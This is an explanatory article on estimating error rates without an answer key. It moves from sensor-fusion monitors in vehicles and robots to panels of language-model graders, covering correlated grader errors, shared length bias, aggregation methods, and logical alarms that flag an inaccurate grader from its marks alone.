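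In the second event, the sensors stayed the same and the process changed. Liquid flowed through two tanks, and the valves changed gradually, as if one pipe were clogging and another eroding. The noise estimate for the liquid-level sensor remained accurate. The estimate for the inflow sensor was 0.33, when its true noise was 0.16, 5,000 readings after the valves had stopped changing (83 minutes at one reading a second). Das and Narasimhan expect the estimate to converge with more data. Until it does, the change in the plant would make a healthy sensor appear to an operator to be failing.

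### Monitors that detect surprise

A *Kalman filter*, the standard tool for tracking moving objects, predicts each measurement from the previous ones and corrects itself using the difference between the prediction and the measurement. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how to diagnose sensors from these differences. The filter divides each squared difference by its expected value, and a moving average of the result for each sensor exposes slow degradation. If the problem looks like random noise, the filter can give the sensor less weight. If it looks like a bias or a scale error, the filter can estimate the error and subtract it.

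In the book's example, a storm causes the camera's measurements to fail the test repeatedly while the radar's stay normal. The pattern of deviations shows which sensors have become less accurate, but the cause can still be outside the sensors.

Learned models can detect a wider range of unexpected events. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, trained robot controllers together with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the robot's sensors will measure over the next 16 steps. When they increased gravity by 50 per cent in the simulation after training, a walking figure fell to its knees and the prediction error rose. When they tripled the gear ratio in a simulated robot arm's elbow, the error more than doubled. The error also peaked clearly when they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick.

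The first of these is a change in the world and the second is a change in the machine, but both raise the total prediction error. Domberg and Schildbach state that the error alone does not reveal the cause. They found, however, that changes to the whole environment tend to cause small errors in many measurements, while changes to one part cause larger errors near that part. This resembles the difference between harder conditions and a camera failure in the table of events. But they base this pattern on a handful of demonstrations and do not report how often it would lead to the right diagnosis.

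Some filters adapt once they detect a change. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*, added a small neural network that monitors a learned filter's prediction errors and scores how unreliable the filter has become. When the score exceeds a threshold, the filter retrains itself to predict the next measurement better, and it retrains faster when the score is higher. The method needs no correct answers during operation, although the detector is trained on labelled examples beforehand.

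In one simulation, the motion of the tracked object became more erratic at an unknown moment. The table gives the mean squared error in position, converted from decibels:

| Filter | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Learned filter, never adapts | 0.29 |
| Learned filter, adapts all the time | 0.49 |
| Learned filter, adapts after a detected change | 0.13 |
| Ordinary Kalman filter, unaware of the change | 0.33 |

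Adapting constantly worked worse than not adapting at all, probably because the filter kept adjusting to noise. Zhang and colleagues' method has the same trade-off as any moving window, because a longer window is less affected by isolated fluctuations but reacts later.

The same detector responded to changes in the object's motion, in the sensor's noise and in the relation between the two. That helps with tracking but not with diagnosis. A filter that adapts only to reduce its own prediction errors could also learn to follow a drifting sensor, since its predictions would then match the drifting measurements.

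### When a failure is both kinds of event

A network trained on dry roads may misjudge distances in snow, raising its error variance from 9 to perhaps 30, even though its software and camera work as before. Error variance describes a predictor under particular conditions, so it can rise when either the predictor or the conditions change.

Safety standards treat the two cases separately. Possenti and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 covers hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. The network in snow falls under ISO 21448, and a broken camera falls under ISO 26262. Possenti and colleagues add a category of *synergistic* faults, in which several causes interact.

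Suppose that neither a scratched lens under an overcast sky nor a clean lens in low sun increases the cameras' error variance, but a scratched lens in low sun raises it from 4 to 16. Replacing the lens or waiting for the sun to move would each remove the whole increase, so it can't be divided into a part due to the scratch and a part due to the sun. To choose between these remedies, the vehicle needs information about what happens when one cause changes and the other does not.

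A safety report for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule of thumb for a vehicle that compares its sensor readings with a model of its surroundings. If one sensor or a related group disagrees with the model, those sensors are probably wrong. If the disagreement persists, there may be an external cause, such as sun dazzling the cameras. If many sensors disagree with the model, the world has probably changed in a way the model did not predict. The rule is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't help when sensors share an error and therefore all agree.

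### Evidence that separates the causes

A second unit of the same model helps distinguish damage from difficult conditions. If the vehicle carries two identical pairs of cameras and only one pair gets worse in the low sun, that pair is probably damaged. If both get worse, conditions or a common design weakness are more likely. Identical units tend to share errors, so putting both pairs in one trio would make them seem more accurate than they are. The computer should therefore estimate each pair's error variance in a separate trio with the laser and the network.

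Detecting an error that several sensors share requires a sensor that works on a different principle. Suppose fog adds a shared error with a variance of 25 to the laser, cameras and network, but not to the radar. As in the earlier fog example, the radar then looks like the faulty sensor, with an estimated error variance of 29 instead of 4. The output variances distinguish this case from a radar failure. In fog, the radar's is 104 and the laser's is 126, but if the radar had failed, they would be 129 and 101. If the scales are right, the fog values imply that the optical sensors share an error.

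Adding sensors of similar design helps much less. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90 per cent of objects, a majority of them will detect 99.1 per cent. They caution that all five may miss an object that was not in the training data. If all five miss the same 5 per cent of objects, and their other misses are independent, the majority detects only about 95 per cent, even though each sensor still detects 90 per cent.

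They also recommend separate monitors for the environment, such as a light sensor that detects when it is too dark for a drone to fly safely. Such a monitor can show that conditions changed when the predictors' errors did, though it does not measure the errors themselves. In the traffic example, if a sensor detected fog when all the output variances rose, that would be good evidence that the rise came from a common error.

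The vehicle can also create its own test. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that two different causes can trigger the same warning. For example, a camera may find few distinct points in an image because its lens is damaged or because it faces a blank surface. When the robot turns towards a textured surface, the number of points should recover if the blank surface was the cause, but not if the lens is damaged.

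Their algorithm predicts the warnings that each possible fault would cause after each possible movement. It then chooses a movement that makes the faults easy to tell apart without taking the robot too far off course. In a demonstration, a space robot that navigated by camera turned this way and correctly distinguished sensor damage, a rapidly changing scene and poor visibility. The method requires knowing beforehand how each fault affects the warnings. It also assumes that only one fault is present at a time, which rules out combinations such as the scratched lens in low sun.

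The most direct way to test for a common error is to measure a known distance. In the fog example, the laser's typical error is 5.1 metres, but its estimated typical error is 1 metre. If the vehicle knows its position accurately, it can use a map to work out its distance from a surveyed sign and compare that with the laser's reading. A laser working normally is wrong by more than 3 metres about once in 370 readings, while the laser in fog is wrong by that much more than half the time. Checking five signs would therefore reveal the problem with a probability of about 98 per cent. The signs must be far enough apart for the fog's effect to differ between them, because five readings in the same patch of fog may all contain the same error.

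## Panels of language models that grade without an answer key

Companies that build products on language models often use other language models to grade the output, because human graders are slow and expensive. Suppose three models mark each of several thousand answers correct or incorrect, and nobody has checked the answers. The company wants to know how often each grader is wrong.

Each grader is a two-label classifier, so the three-classifier equations can estimate the graders' error rates if they err independently within each class. That assumption is doubtful for language models. Developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. Many also share stylistic biases, such as scoring long answers higher, and some items are hard for every grader. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three model graders that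 judged whether software agents had completed web tasks. The graders recognised 84 to 88 per cent of the successes in the shortest third of the recordings, but only 18 to 48 per cent in the longest third. If one grader misses a success in a long recording, the other two probably miss it too.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another 12,032 in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For each pair of models, they counted only the questions both got wrong, because two accurate models often agree even when their errors are unrelated. The questions given to the 71 models had three wrong options each, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Most questions given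 to the 349 models had ten options, and the average pair gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random choice.

Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options would tempt anyone. But agreement also depended on the models. In the larger group, pairs from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and pairs with the same architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Picking the best available graders therefore makes the independence assumption less accurate.

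Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model made the same mistake. The effect was often largest for models from the grader's own company. The method also understated the accuracy of models better than the grader.

Models can share errors more strongly in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

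Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a panel of nine graders from seven model families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The errors of two graders had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of *effective votes*, the number of independent graders whose average would be equally noisy:

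9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

With the same correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of graders would provide only about 2.6 effective votes (1/0.39). Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes for a panel of 32 judges.

Some of these items are ambiguous, and a model that disagrees with the human majority on them is not clearly wrong. But ambiguity explains only part of the result, since Kohli's panel had only 2.7 effective votes even on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and keeping only the best model from each family did not help. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

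### A shared preference for long answers

Suppose that half of all answers are correct and half are long, and that length has nothing to do with correctness. Graders 1 and 2 like long answers, while grader 3 ignores length. The table shows how often each marks an answer as correct:

| Answer | Graders 1 and 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 95% | 85% |
| Correct and short | 55% | 85% |
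| Incorrect and long | 45% | 15% |
| Incorrect and short | 5% | 15% |

Graders 1 and 2 are right 75 per cent of the time and grader 3 is right 85 per cent of the time. With marks coded as +1 and −1, independent errors would give graders 1 and 2 a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Their shared preference adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, for a total of 0.41. Each has a covariance of 0.35 with grader 3. The three-classifier equations then give

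g1² = 0.41 × 0.35/0.35 = 0.41

g3² = 0.35 × 0.35/0.41 = 0.30

The estimated accuracies are 82 per cent for graders 1 and 2 and 77 per cent for grader 3. The equations therefore rank grader 3, the best grader, last, and an operator who trusted them would give more weight to the two graders that reward length. Nothing in the solution looks wrong, and its estimate that 50 per cent of the answers are correct is accurate. This happens with an error correlation of only 0.21 between graders 1 and 2, about half the average Kohli measured.

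Adding a fourth model whose grades don't depend on length would expose the problem, because different trios of graders would give different estimates. But if every grader were like graders 1 and 2, every trio would give the same estimate of 82 per cent.

### Estimators that allow for shared causes

Methods that assume independence can still work well on some panels. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, combined the answers of nine small models to 1,560 questions. Their method estimates a single reliability for each model from unlabelled answers, using the EM algorithm, and weights the model by it. It was right on 76.9 per cent of the questions, about 2 points better than the best single model. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the same method with weights fitted to correct answers. Estimating the weights accounted for 5.5 points of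 the improvement over a majority vote, and another 8.4 points came from using how often each model gave each answer instead of only its top choice.

They also prove that second- and third-order moments determine the reliabilities when there are three or more options, even if every model does worse than chance. The mirror solution disappears because the proof assumes that a model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. The measurements by Kim and colleagues contradict this assumption. If most of the models choose the same wrong option, the method may treat it as correct. Rozza and colleagues therefore also considered a version with a hidden "lure" that attracts a group of models, but they kept the independent version as the default. Their models had at most 3 billion parameters, and stronger models tend to share more errors. On Kohli's main dataset, Dawid and Skene's method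 scored 70.7 per cent, slightly below the 72.0 per cent of a majority vote.

Knowing each grader's accuracy is not enough to combine their marks safely. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example in which a calculation uses the correct accuracy for every grader but assumes the graders are independent. It gives the wrong label a probability close to 1 because it counts repeated evidence as new evidence. The paper's alternative adds terms for how strongly each pair of graders tends to agree, so redundant agreement counts for less.

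The hidden-variable method in *CARE* has two versions. CARE-SVD uses the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix. A direct link between two graders affects only one entry of this inverse matrix, while an influence shared by many graders produces a simple pattern across the whole matrix. CARE-SVD separates these two effects, then splits the pattern into separate influences, one of which should be the answers' true quality. CARE-Tensor uses the direct links to sort the graders into three nearly independent groups, then decomposes the table of three-way averages, much like the three-view method for estimating loss.

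The researchers tested both versions with 11 to 20 graders per dataset. This table gives the accuracy of the combined grade on the datasets with two labels:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Best other existing method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
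| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

One of the two versions was best on five of the six datasets, but CARE-SVD did worse than a majority vote on three. An operator without an answer key would not know which version to trust. On six other datasets, which had numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six. The largest reported reduction in error, 26.8 per cent, was relative to a majority vote on one dataset. Relative to the best existing method on that dataset, the reduction was about 8 per cent.

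The weak point is deciding which hidden influence is quality. By default, *CARE* treats the strongest influence as quality. In the example with long answers, correctness affects the marks of graders 1 and 2 slightly more than length does. If length affected them more and all the graders shared the preference for long answers, the method would mistake length for quality. A small set of answers graded by people can show which influence is quality.

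*VoirDire* (2026) describes how to measure shared influences by experiment instead of inferring them from the grades. The operator varies something that should not affect the score and records how each grader's score changes. For example, padding an answer with harmless text makes it longer but no more correct, so any rise in its score is a mistake. The method then reduces the effect of these shared changes on the combined grade. It needs no answer key, but it covers only the influences that someone thinks to test.

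### Listing every possible result

Corrada-Emmanuel's method makes no assumption about how the graders' errors are related. It lists every combination of grader accuracies that is consistent with the observed marks, rather than estimating each grader's accuracy. If no combination has all the graders meeting the operator's minimum accuracy, at least one grader must be below it.

Suppose that two graders mark ten answers. Grader 1 marks eight as correct and two as incorrect, while grader 2 marks two as correct and eight as incorrect. Let q be the unknown number of answers that really are correct. Let x be the number of correct answers that a grader marks correctly, and y the number of incorrect answers that it marks correctly. Grader 1's eight "correct" marks consist of x right ones and 10 − q − y wrong ones, so

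y = x + 2 − q

For grader 2, the same reasoning gives y = x + 8 − q. All the counts must be whole numbers, with x between 0 and q and y between 0 and 10 − q. Before we see any marks, there are 286 possible combinations of q, x and y for each grader. These rules leave 27, which the table lists as pairs (x, y):

| Correct answers, q | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Who can exceed 50% on both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
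| 0 | (0,2) | (0,8) | Grader 2 |
| 1 | (0,1) (1,2) | (0,7) (1,8) | Grader 2 |
| 2 | (0,0) (1,1) (2,2) | (0,6) (1,7) (2,8) | Grader 2 |
| 3 | (1,0) (2,1) (3,2) | (0,5) (1,6) (2,7) | Grader 2 |
| 4 | (2,0) (3,1) (4,2) | (0,4) (1,5) (2,6) | Neither |
| 5 | (3,0) (4,1) (5,2) | (0,3) (1,4) (2,5) | Neither |
| 6 | (4,0) (5,1) (6,2) | (0,2) (1,3) (2,4) | Neither |
| 7 | (5,0) (6,1) (7,2) | (0,1) (1,2) (2,3) | Grader 1 |
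| 8 | (6,0) (7,1) (8,2) | (0,0) (1,1) (2,2) | Grader 1 |
| 9 | (7,0) (8,1) | (1,0) (2,1) | Grader 1 |
| 10 | (8,0) | (2,0) | Grader 1 |

If the operator requires more than 50 per cent accuracy on both correct and incorrect answers, no row has both graders passing, so the alarm goes off. It would go off for any requirement above 40 per cent, which is the highest level both graders can reach together and occurs when q is 5. The alarm does not identify the bad grader, which is grader 2 if eight answers are correct but grader 1 if two are.

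This version uses only each grader's totals, but comparing the marks item by item can reveal more. Suppose both graders mark five answers as correct but choose opposite sets of five. Their totals are identical, so the table for this case would include a row in which both are perfect. Yet exactly one of them is right on every item, so they cannot both exceed 50 per cent on either class. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives a similar example with three labels.

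If the graders agree on every item, the alarm cannot go off, even when the requirement is 100 per cent accuracy, because their marks might all be correct.

### Tests on language-model graders

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, tested the two-label version on 281 arithmetic problems answered by Google's PaLM 2 model. Three other models marked the answers. The last two columns show how well they really did:

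| Grader | Marked incorrect | Marked correct | Incorrect answers caught | Correct answers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 146 | 135 | 57% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 254 | 11% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 47 | 89% | 48% |

Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as incorrect, so it can have caught more than half of the incorrect answers only if there were at most 53 of them. GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 47 answers, so it can have recognised more than half of the correct ones only if there were at most 93. If both limits held, there could be at most 146 answers, but there were 281. At least one of the two graders must therefore fail a 50 per cent requirement, and in fact both do. The other two pairs do not trigger the alarm.

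The three-classifier equations also fail on these marks, giving a complex number for the share of incorrect answers. Sampling noise could be the cause, since one covariance is slightly negative but within one standard error of zero. The alarm's conclusion doesn't depend on judging whether noise is the cause.

The 2025 test used 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders decide which of two models gave the better response or declare a tie. The graders were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors. The panel preferred the first model 5 times and the second 10 times, and declared 10 ties. GPT-4 preferred the first model 4 times and the second 18 times, and declared 3 ties.

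These totals should set off the alarm only for required accuracies above 67 per cent, but Corrada-Emmanuel reports a threshold of 46 per cent. Suppose that the first model was really better 6 times and the second 15 times, with 4 ties. The authors could then be right on 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4 ties, and GPT-4 on 4 of the 6, all 15 and 3 of the 4 ties. Both would be at least 67 per cent accurate on every label, and the item-by-item counts in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* also allow this result.

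Other human experts had also judged these comparisons, and GPT-4 matched their majority verdict on only about 14 per cent of the ties. The method can miss a failure that large because it allows for every possible answer key, including ones with few ties.

### How much a certain answer is worth

When the alarm goes off, its conclusion is certain, provided that the items have correct answers and the operator has counted the marks correctly. The conclusion doesn't require independence, a minimum sample size or a theory of how the graders work. But it applies only to the items in the test. A good grader can fall below 50 per cent on four difficult answers by bad luck, and the alarm would then be correct but provide little evidence about the grader's general ability.

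The bounds also limit error rates only from below. If two graders with two labels disagree on 20 per cent of the items, their error rates must average at least 10 per cent, since one of them is wrong on each of those items. There is no useful upper limit, because both graders may be wrong on the items where they agree. Kohli's nine graders were unanimous on 319 items, and their shared answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1 per cent). If their errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been about 0.02 per cent. The alarm cannot detect these shared errors, and the measurements suggest that they are common.

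Outside knowledge makes the bounds much more informative. In the arithmetic test, suppose the operator had known that PaLM 2 got at least half of the problems wrong, which means at least 141 incorrect answers. Mistral Large could then have caught at most 27 of them, or 19 per cent. Without checking any answers, the operator would have known for certain that Mistral Large was failing.

Ameur and colleagues propose a compromise between the moment equations and the purely logical approach. The operator sets a limit on how far the covariances and the third-order moment may differ from their values under independence, then calculates every success rate compatible with that limit. In one simulation with a shared influence, the true success rate of the agent under test was 52.5 per cent, and the equations that assume independence gave 50.2 per cent. Allowing for half of the actual dependence gave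 a range of 45.7 to 54.7 per cent, and allowing for all of it gave 41.3 to 59.7 per cent.

No one can determine the limit from the grades alone, so Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of the items whenever there is money for it. In their simulations, the average error of the independence equations rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the graders' errors became more dependent. With human labels for a random 10 per cent of the items, the average error stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points.
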